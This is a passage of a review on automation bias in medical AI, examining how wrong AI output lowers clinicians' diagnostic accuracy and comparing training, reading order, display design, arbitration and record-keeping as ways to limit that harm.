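These averages cover all six patients, including the three for whom both groups saw good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the differences on the other three were twice as large, about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. Training did not fully protect these physicians from the effects of wrong advice.

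Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly with the flawed advice, or much worse.

The trial also had no unaided group, so the differences between its groups combine the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. An earlier trial from the same research group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives an idea of the benefit. Trained physicians scored 71.4% with access to a language model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. That is nearly as large as the 28-point difference in reasoning on the patients with flawed advice. The two trials had different participants and may have used different cases, so we can't simply subtract one figure from the other. Still, physicians who saw the errors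 may have done worse mainly because they did not get good advice. Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations significantly degrade physicians' performance, but the trial shows this only in comparison with right recommendations, not with no AI.

In the earlier trial, the language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. The physicians evidently didn't use some of its good advice, or didn't get that advice with their own prompts. In the later trial, trained physicians accepted some bad advice. A course that only raises or lowers trust in AI can't solve both problems, because more trust would have helped in the earlier trial and less trust in the later one.

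Part of the difficulty may be that it is harder to teach clinicians to recognize a chatbot's mistakes than an ECG program's. A cardiologist can list the few things an ECG program commonly mistakes for atrial fibrillation, but a language model can be wrong about nearly any disease, in fluent prose. The researchers in this trial also wrote the errors into the advice themselves, so knowing the model's usual mistakes may not have helped clinicians much in finding them.

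### Practising on wrong output

Several papers recommend more specific training. Conti and colleagues call for targeted programmes in breast imaging, and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* calls for teaching young pathologists about AI's limitations early, because they were the most vulnerable to its errors. That study also suggests using measures of confidence in the decision, which would give pathologists information about the individual case. A review of AI for sepsis, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, proposes simulations with intentionally wrong recommendations. It also proposes that clinicians look for contradictions and pause when the AI's output conflicts with their bedside findings.

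These proposals are sensible, but none of these papers tested them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with practice using a chatbot. To find out whether practice on errors works, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to either that practice or the same number of hours of general teaching about AI, then test both groups on new cases. The test would need to include both right and wrong output, because trainees who had merely learned to reject everything would score very well if all the output were wrong.

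Clinicians can also learn a system's weaknesses from feedback after each case. Feedback may have helped the physicians in Groh and colleagues' skin experiment resist wrong suggestions, but all of them received it, so we can't tell how much it helped. The readers in Seoul, who received no feedback, followed a much weaker AI only slightly less often than a better one.

Clinicians get feedback slowly and unevenly. A radiologist who recalls a woman because the software wrongly marked her image may learn within weeks that she is healthy. If the software leaves a cancer unmarked and the radiologist misses it too, the cancer may not be found until the next screening round, and the radiologist may never hear about it. Experience with a product could therefore teach radiologists to doubt its marks while they still trust it when it marks nothing. A department could correct this by collecting the cancers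 its software missed and having radiologists review them with the original output on the screen.

### The duty in the EU AI Act

As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These people must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard it.

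The requirement doesn't yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the rules for AI in medical devices and other regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have to comply from 2 December 2027.

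A manufacturer might try to satisfy the duty about automation bias with a sentence in the manual or on the opening screen, much like the mild warning that made no measurable difference in Kunar and Watson's first experiment. Evidence for stronger warnings is limited, because the order to ignore prompts worked only in part, and only on volunteers without medical training. The duty to make a system's limitations understandable looks more useful. A manufacturer could meet it by showing mammogram readers the kinds of cancer that its software most often leaves unmarked, or by listing the skin conditions that its software was never trained to recognise.

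Readers can be fully aware of automation bias and still follow a wrong output, so a regulator that checks only for awareness could approve a product without learning how often this happens. Strong and colleagues point to a US counterpart, an FDA guiding principle on transparency for devices that use machine learning. It focuses on the performance of the human and the AI together, which is closer to the outcome that matters to patients. A manufacturer could measure that performance separately for right and wrong output, with and without its proposed warning or training.

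## Reading order and display designs that limit the harm

Warnings and training depend on clinicians remembering them at the right moment. A hospital or manufacturer can instead change when the AI output appears, what it looks like or who sees it. Such a change applies to every case, but it affects correct output as well as wrong output, so it can also reduce the AI's benefit.

### Answering before the output appears

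In AI-second reading, the reader records a judgement before the software displays anything. This should help most against errors of omission, because the reader can't cut the search short on seeing that the software has marked nothing. But the reader can still give up a correct answer once the output appears, as the breast radiologists in Milan did in about a third of the readings with an altered category.

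*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-ray images of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's confidence in every finding from the start, with a red triangle beside any finding that scored 60% or more. The other eight saw the same output only after giving provisional answers, which they could then change. The accuracy figures in the table cover only the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

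| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| False positives where the AI was wrong | 41% | 36% |
| Missed findings where the AI was wrong | 27% | 25% |
| Images on which readers found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who answered first were 4 points more accurate where the AI was wrong, but with standard errors of 2 and 4 points, this could easily be chance. Nobody read the images without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much the wrong output lowered accuracy in either order. If the differences are real, answering first raises accuracy by 4 points where the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 where the AI is right. It would then raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong about more than a third of the findings, and this AI's error rate across all 33 findings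 was about 6%.

The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The radiologists in Milan changed their answers far more often, perhaps because the AI's category was only one step from their own, whereas the veterinary radiologists would have had to reopen a list of 33 findings they had just finished. Never revising an answer protects a reader from wrong output, but it also removes the benefit of correct output.

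Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not measurably slow the radiologists. It may have had the drawback of making them less likely to seek a second opinion. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. Disagreeing with the AI seems to have prompted more of those who saw its output from the start to ask for help.

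*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested reading order with 20 students. Targets were much rarer, with a cancer in one mammogram in ten. Each student searched 1,000 mammograms with red boxes visible from the start, and 1,000 on which they answered before seeing any box and then answered again. Answering first reduced overall misses from 29% to 21%, mainly because students missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place. They had presumably found these cancers before the box could draw their attention elsewhere.

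Answering before seeing the boxes should prevent students from missing cancers that have no box, but it made no clear difference to those misses. False boxes on normal mammograms also caused about as many false alarms in either order. When the box was correct, answering first raised misses from 6% to 11%. Since 60% of the cancers had correct boxes, students missed 3 more of every 100 cancers as a result. More accurate software would probably increase these extra misses, because more cancers would have correct boxes, and there would be fewer misplaced boxes to guard against. Students took 1.3 seconds to give the first answer and about half a second more to give the second.

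Clinicians who know that AI output will follow may also give a less careful first answer than they would without AI. Kunar cites an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected to see CAD marks later covered less of the image in their first search than people working without CAD. The FDA suggests withholding the output on a random share of cases in experiments. Doing the same in a clinic might counter this problem, but those patients would lose the AI's help.

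### Output on request

Interactive CAD hides its marks until the reader clicks on a place that looks suspicious, then shows whether the software marked that place and how suspicious it rated it. False marks elsewhere can't distract the reader, and a mammogram without marks looks like any other, so the absence of marks can't reassure the reader. But the software can't point out a cancer that the reader has overlooked. If it wrongly shows nothing where the reader clicks, the reader gets that wrong answer while still undecided.

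In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013), Hupse, Samulski and colleagues had nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations with ordinary prompts and with interactive CAD. The readers' score for locating cancers while keeping false alarms low rose from 0.57 unaided to 0.62 with interactive CAD, but did not change with ordinary prompts. This is good evidence that interactive CAD helps overall, but the published averages don't separate out the cases the software got wrong.

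Kunar did separate them, in another experiment with students. After answering, the students could ask to see the CAD result, and did so for only 34% of the images. They made fewer false alarms than when boxes appeared automatically (17% compared with 30%), but missed more cancers (32% compared with 26%). The extra misses came mainly from cancers that CAD would have boxed correctly. Miss rates did not differ significantly when the box was misplaced or absent.

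The lower rate of false alarms seems to have come mostly from students not looking at the output. When they asked for it and saw a false box, they raised more false alarms than in the automatic condition, perhaps because people ask when they are already unsure. Some students also made little effort. Kunar discarded 14% of the data because of implausible response times, and many of the discarded answers had taken less than a fifth of a second. Radiologists would presumably take more care, but those in the Dutch experiment by Hupse and colleagues also made limited use of interactive CAD.

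### Graded marks and the form of the display

An ordinary prompt either appears or doesn't, so a region that barely passes the threshold gets the same mark as an obvious cancer. The veterinary experiment shows how much such a mark can affect what radiologists report. Those who saw the AI's output from the start reported a finding 20% of the time when the AI's confidence in it was between 55% and 59%, and 48% of the time when it was between 60% and 65% and a red triangle appeared. Among those who answered before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%.

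The radiologists could see the exact percentage in every case, and a few points of confidence can hardly justify such a jump, so the triangle must have caused much of it. A wrong output that barely crosses the threshold can therefore be far more persuasive than its score warrants. Removing the triangle might prevent this, but Fogliato and colleagues didn't test that.

A graded mark varies in size or colour with how suspicious the software rates the tissue. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008), film readers saw larger prompts where the software rated a lesion more likely to be malignant. They were more likely to recall women whose mammograms had larger prompts, including women without cancer. Grading may therefore reduce the influence of wrong prompts with low ratings and increase the influence of those with high ratings. The comparison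 can't confirm this, because larger prompts also marked more suspicious tissue, and readers might have recalled those women anyway.

*Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) varied whether radiologists reading chest radiographs saw text, a confidence score and an overlay on the image. The display affected how well they detected lung nodules and masses, and they did not perform best with the one they preferred. These results cover detection overall, so they don't show which display is safest when the AI is wrong.

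It does suggest that hospitals shouldn't choose a display by asking readers which one they like. Kayser and colleagues' participants likewise preferred written explanations, which misled them more than heatmaps did.

### A second person who can overrule the AI

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and arbitrators settle disagreements. If AI replaces the second reader, its output can be shown only to the arbitrators. The first reader then works without seeing it, so the AI's failure to mark a cancer can't affect how that person searches the image.

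Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this arrangement on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, using a Google system. Twenty-two screening readers arbitrated in pairs. They examined the current mammograms and any earlier ones, then saw the first reader's opinion and the AI's boxes at the same time. For comparison, they also arbitrated cases in which both original readers were human.

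In the arbitrated cases, the AI had flagged 3,124 women without cancer for recall, and the arbitrators overruled it for 2,307 of them (73.8%). The human first reader had also recalled some of the other 817, so those errors can't all be attributed to the AI. After arbitration, specificity was 96.8% with AI as second reader and 96.5% with two human readers, so the AI's false alarms did not increase unnecessary recalls overall.

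These readers resisted wrong output far better than the radiologists in Cologne. Several features of the London experiment may have helped:

- About 93% of all the arbitrated cases were negative, so "no recall" was usually the right answer.
- The arbitrators often had a human opinion in front of them that contradicted the AI's.
- During training, they had reviewed 100 cases that showed both the AI's decision and the truth.

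The experiment can't separate these influences, and the training is the easiest for a hospital to copy.

The same scepticism led the arbitrators to overrule 93 correct AI recalls, 80 of them for cancers that were found only later, either between screening rounds or at the next round. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had recalled about a third of all such cancers. After arbitration, only 8% to 9% were still recalled, only slightly more than the figure of about 6% with two human readers.

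Researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had boxed the wrong place. The arbitrators were right to reject those boxes, even though the women did have cancer. False boxes may also have made correct ones less convincing. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all the women with cancer.

Arbitration also can't correct a miss shared by the first reader and the AI, because neither recalls the woman and the case never reaches the arbitrators. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), counted 40 cancers that two human readers had detected but a human and the AI missed, and classed 35 of them as high risk. The AI still raised the total number of cancers detected before arbitration.

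Using AI as the second reader increased arbitrations in the London experiment by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues still estimate that total reading time would fall by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

In a simpler arrangement, a human sees the AI's marks and makes the final decision alone. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms with boxes drawn by either an AI or one of five other radiologists. Across both sources, the reviewers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 missed cancers. As in Nottingham, readers coped better with false marks than with missing ones, though some of the missed cancers were probably hard to see in any case.

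When first readings were equally wrong, the odds that the reviewer reached the right decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI. The researchers attribute this to greater scrutiny of AI, but the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. Reviewers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses.

Better evidence that scrutiny matters comes from randomly revealing or concealing who had made the first reading. Revealing it raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. The label is easy to add, but it made no significant difference to accuracy in Gaube and colleagues' chest radiograph experiment. It also didn't make AI a better first reader than a human in Strasbourg, where final accuracy was 80.8% after an AI reading and 85.0% after a human one because the AI raised more false alarms.

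### Thresholds and withheld output

A lower threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked but adds false marks, and the Nottingham readers spent longer on mammograms with many marks. In the film study of graded prompts, the software found about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications, with 2.5 false marks per examination. The newer Google system placed 0.12 false boxes per examination, so readers using it would have far fewer false marks to dismiss.

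*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a live test in which AI selected mammograms for an additional human review. The researchers then calculated how the results would have differed with a higher threshold.

| | Lower threshold (used) | Higher threshold (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations flagged for review | 1,345 | 896 |
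| Women recalled | 55 | 45 |
| Additional cancers found | 11 | 10 |

The lower threshold therefore required 449 more reviews and 10 more recalls to find one more cancer, whereas the higher threshold would have required about 90 reviews for each cancer. One additional cancer is too few to estimate the ratio reliably, but the result shows that lowering the threshold can sharply increase the number of reviews needed to find another cancer. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading. The test measured the extra work created by more flags, but not whether readers become less careful when a mammogram has no flag.

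Software can also withhold its output when its confidence is low. In the hypothetical reader study used earlier, correct output raised readers' accuracy by 7 percentage points and wrong output lowered it by 25. Suppose the software flags 600 cases as uncertain and would get 200 of them wrong. Withholding its output on those cases would prevent 50 reader errors (25% of 200) and lose 28 correct answers (7% of 400), for a net gain of 22 correct answers. Withholding helps when the share of uncertain cases the software would get wrong is above the break-even share, which is about 22% in this example.

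This calculation assumes that readers respond to the remaining output as before. They might trust it more because they know the software shows only high-confidence results, and would then be easier to mislead when one of those results is wrong. The display also has to distinguish "no result" from "nothing found". If both appear as an image without marks, withholding the output will falsely reassure readers, just as failing to mark a cancer does.

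The closest design in the screening literature is decision referral, in which AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) lists a retrospective study of it at eight German screening units. A retrospective calculation can estimate how many cases the AI would decide correctly, but it can't show how radiologists would behave on the cases they receive.

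### Which designs have the strongest evidence

The table ranks the designs by how well researchers have tested them on wrong output.

| Design | Evidence with wrong output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent first reading, then arbitration | 22 screening readers overruled 74% of 3,124 false recalls | More arbitrations, and 93 correct recalls overruled |
| Recorded answer before AI output | Mixed results from radiologists, veterinary radiologists and students | Less benefit from right output |
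| Output on request | Fewer false alarms among students, but no fewer misses on unmarked cancers | Readers seldom ask for it |
| Graded marks | Larger false prompts accompanied more recalls, with no direct comparison against uniform marks | Confident errors may become more persuasive |
| Different thresholds | Counts of flags, recalls and cancers, but no measure of the effect on readers | More false marks or more unmarked cancers |
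| Output withheld when uncertain | Simulation only | Loss of right output on the withheld cases |

Arbitration comes first because Warren and colleagues used thousands of mistakes made by a real system, and readers who do this work routinely. It is also the hardest design to use elsewhere because, for example, an emergency physician who reads an ECG at night may have no colleague available to arbitrate.

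Other designs remain proposals. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box and having the AI compare new mammograms with earlier ones. They also mention sending the AI's most confident recalls directly for further tests, which would save time but remove the people who overruled most of its false alarms. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. This might make them think harder, but it would make disagreeing more work than agreeing. The Rhode Island experiment gave weak evidence that radiologists follow the AI more when they believe its results will stay on record, so asking for reasons only when they disagree could increase the errors it is meant to prevent.

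## How much of the loss appears in clinical practice

Readers in the Nottingham experiment found 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. But the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases the researchers had chosen. A screening service may read a thousand mammograms or more for each cancer its software leaves unmarked, and its radiologists work under different conditions.

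### Why a clinic might differ from an experiment

The total harm depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much accuracy readers lose each time. Experiments are designed to include more AI errors than readers would see in practice. In the Nottingham experiment, the AI left 14 of 40 cancers (35%) unmarked, a far larger share than a current product would in ordinary screening.

Experiments may also overstate how much accuracy clinicians lose per AI error. Errors planted by researchers can fall on cases that readers would otherwise get right, whereas real AI errors tend to fall on hard cases. Mistakes in an experiment also harm no patients, so a radiologist who dismisses a faint mass may not take the second look they would take in practice.

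Other differences could make the loss larger in practice. Hall quotes an editorial by the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. The Nottingham readers had little experience with AI, so they had not built up that trust. The concern is realistic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites, the live data differed enough from the test data that the researchers had to reset the system's thresholds.

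Screening is also repetitive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most without cancer. Tired radiologists may rely on the AI more. Participants in an experiment also know that someone will score every answer, whereas in a clinic a mammogram reported as normal may not be reviewed again until the woman finds a lump.

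An experiment with fixed images can leave out some errors. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, point out that in live ultrasound scanning the operator selects the images the AI receives. An operator who already thinks a nodule is harmless might save an unrevealing view, and the AI might then classify the nodule as harmless too.

### Ten thousand screened women

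Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening, 60 have cancer and the AI leaves 10% of the cancers unmarked. A loss of 32 points on those 6 cancers means about 2 more missed cancers. The AI may also help readers find some of the other 54. The gain that would cancel the loss is:

6 × 32 / 54 = 3.6 points

The 10% is an assumption, but *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives figures for a commercial system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. On past mammograms, the older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. If only a top score counts as a mark, the calculation becomes:

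| | Assumed | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers unmarked | 10% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Unmarked cancers among 60 | 6 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Extra misses at a 32-point loss | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Gain on the other cancers that cancels them | 3.6 points | 4.7 points | 2.2 points |

A product that also marks findings on examinations scoring 8 or 9 would leave fewer cancers unmarked. But these shares exclude interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers.

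*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* includes interval cancers. It covers 122,969 Norwegian examinations, each read by two people without AI. For every 10,000 examinations, screening found 61 cancers, and another 17 were interval cancers. At the newer version's rates, the AI would not give a top score to about 4 of the 61 and 9 of the 17. The two readers had therefore found only about 4 of these 13 cancers, or 30%, whereas a Nottingham reader working alone found 71% of the cancers the AI missed.

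A 32-point loss is impossible on these 13 cancers because readers detect fewer than 32% of them without AI. If AI made readers miss the same proportion of the cancers they would otherwise detect as in Nottingham (45%), the loss would be about 13 points, or just under 2 cancers per 10,000 women. The loss per unmarked cancer would be less than half the laboratory figure, but about as many women would be affected as in the table because there are more unmarked cancers.

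A gain of a few points elsewhere would offset those misses in the total, but it would benefit different women.

### CAD in American clinics

Computer-aided detection (CAD) became widely used in the United States with little evidence that it made radiologists more accurate. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998, Medicare raised its payments for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

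In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on 43 facilities in three states, including seven that had started using CAD between 1998 and 2002. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. They also separately analyzed 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD.

| | Without CAD | With CAD |
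|---|---|---|
| Fenton's team, seven facilities: sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Fenton's team, seven facilities: specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists: sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists: specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Lehman and colleagues, 107 radiologists: sensitivity | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Lehman and colleagues, 107 radiologists: specificity | 89.6% | 90.7% |

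Of these differences, only the fall in specificity in the first study and the fall in sensitivity among the 107 radiologists were statistically significant. In the first study, biopsies also rose by about 20%, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed (4.15 before CAD and 4.20 after).

The two studies therefore suggest different harms. Fenton's team found more false alarms, as one would expect if radiologists acted on CAD's false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even on an optimistic view of CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer found. Their own study points instead to missed cancers, and they cite an experiment by Taplin and colleagues in which readers were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it.

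Researchers disputed both the results and their causes. In a 2008 study by Gromet, CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. In a commentary quoted by Pillar of HealthManagement.org, Fenton later suggested that better digital images might have obscured any effect of CAD that earlier studies could detect. Inexperience with CAD doesn't seem to explain the lack of benefit, because Lehman and colleagues' results didn't change when they excluded each radiologist's first year with it.

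The 6.3-point fall among the 107 radiologists is the closest result in these data to the loss that experiments measure. Its size can be roughly checked against the British trial of an early CAD program, which missed about 16 of 60 cancers. If CAD in American clinics missed the same share and did not help radiologists find the rest, a loss of about 24 points on the cancers it missed would produce the overall fall. A loss of that size is within the range that experiments have found.

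But this confirmation is weak. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in these as in all the study's mammograms read without CAD, they would include about 226 cancers, and the fall would amount to roughly 14 of them. Some of the radiologists had used CAD at one site but not at another, and the women at those sites may have differed. Lehman and colleagues also acknowledge that radiologists might have used CAD more for difficult mammograms, and they advise caution about the subgroup. Neither study examined the marks on individual mammograms, so nobody can tell whether the missed cancers were the ones CAD had left unmarked.

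### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial removes most of these doubts about who received AI because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination, and the software marked suspicious findings for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

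| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main result was reassuring about whether AI-supported screening would lead to more interval cancers. The rate was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening, and the 95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, stayed below the 20% increase that the researchers had set in advance as the limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was 11 cancers and could easily be chance. It also reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

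The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced before the next round, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed undetected for longer than the follow-up. Finding them early may still help some of these women, but the higher sensitivity doesn't mean that AI prevented 76 dangerous misses.

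A trial like this can show whether a whole programme does better or worse with AI, but not what happened in the cases where the AI was wrong, because a larger gain elsewhere can hide a large loss there. At the rate given above, the older software version, which MASAI used, would not have given a top score to about 34 of the 262 cancers found by standard reading. If radiologists in the AI group missed 45% of a similar set of 34 because the AI hadn't flagged them, they would have missed about 15 cancers. The group would still have found 76 more in total if it gained 91 elsewhere. The interval cancer results don't rule out such a loss either, because the confidence interval runs from about 33 fewer interval cancers to 17 more.

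Even a list of the cancers that the AI missed wouldn't show whether its output made readers less accurate. An examination without a top score normally had only one reader, so if that reader missed a cancer, the cause might be the AI's influence or the absence of a second reader. An earlier trial of CAD, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), has the same problem because it compared one reader using CAD with two readers working without it.

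### Real errors in a randomised pathology trial

The lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues comes closer to measuring the loss at a realistic error rate, because its AI made its own mistakes and the researchers recorded diagnoses with and without it. Four senior and four junior pathologists read every case both ways, in random order. Their tasks included telling a primary tumour from one that had spread from elsewhere and judging whether uncertain tissue samples taken during surgery were malignant.

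Wrong AI output overturned a correct diagnosis in 12 of 5,264 aided readings, or 0.2%. Multiplying three shares shows why the figure is so small:

- The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings (2.3%).
- The pathologist had been right without AI in 34 of those 120 (28%).
- The pathologist gave up the right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 12 of those 34 (35%).

When pathologists had diagnosed a case correctly on their own and then saw a wrong AI output, they adopted the wrong answer about a third of the time. There were only 34 such readings, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

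The first two shares kept the total low. In 81 of the 93 readings where pathologists agreed with a wrong AI, they had already been wrong without it. The full breakdown also gives an exact conditional accuracy loss of 6.7 points, compared with the earlier upper bound of about 11. The pathologists were right in 34 of the 120 readings without AI and 26 with it.

Of the 15 cases the AI got wrong, 13 were in the hardest third, which the researchers defined as the cases pathologists diagnosed least accurately without AI. All 15 were also among the 242 cases on which the AI was least confident, but the display didn't show its confidence. Seeing it would have given pathologists some reason to doubt those outputs.

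The 0.2% would be higher for a less accurate system. The same AI was wrong about 103 of 386 consecutive patients (27%) when the researchers tested it on predicting whether a tumour had spread to the lymph nodes, a task the trial didn't include. If the other two shares stayed the same, wrong output would overturn a correct diagnosis in 2.7% of readings, more than ten times as often as in the trial. The trial was also an experiment, in which all eight pathologists came from one hospital, knew they were in a study and made no decisions about live patients.

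### What a hospital would have to record

Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. This would reveal a rise in the AI's error rate but not how often clinicians followed the errors. To measure the loss itself, a hospital would have to record four things for each case:

- The clinician's first judgement, locked before the AI output appears.
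- The AI output exactly as displayed, including the position of any marks, the score, the threshold and the software version.
- The clinician's final judgement.
- The patient's true diagnosis, from a biopsy, further tests or long enough follow-up.

Without the first judgement, the hospital can't tell correct reads that were overturned from cases the clinician would have got wrong anyway, and the other three records could be misleading. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 cancers missed at screening in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI had located only 3 of them, but the other 15 may not all be its fault, because half of the 18 were found on MRI and may have been invisible on the mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists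 who knew about the later diagnosis re-examined the screening images for 46 interval cancers and still classed 41% as truly negative.

Recording a first judgement may itself prevent some errors of omission, so a hospital that normally shows the AI output from the start could undercount these errors if it measured them this way. It could instead estimate them by withholding the AI on a random sample of examinations and comparing how many cancers readers find with and without it.

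The log should cover every case, rather than only disagreements, so that it doesn't single out the clinicians who overrule the AI.

The hospital would also have to wait for the true diagnosis, which may take two years or more when a reader misses a cancer. It could learn the diagnosis sooner for ECGs and chest radiographs when a blood test or CT scan soon follows, but patients who have those follow-up tests are not typical of everyone who has an ECG or chest radiograph.

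The main obstacle in screening is the small number of cases. At the newer software version's rate, 10,000 examinations would include about 4 unflagged cancers that readers can find without AI. Estimating the share that readers dismiss after seeing the AI output, to within 10 percentage points, would require about 95 such cancers, or about 240,000 examinations. One hospital would need decades to collect that many, so hospitals would have to pool their records. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a study that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If AI analysed all their mammograms, the study would include about 280 of these cancers, enough to measure the loss well, provided that the radiologists record what they thought before they saw the output.
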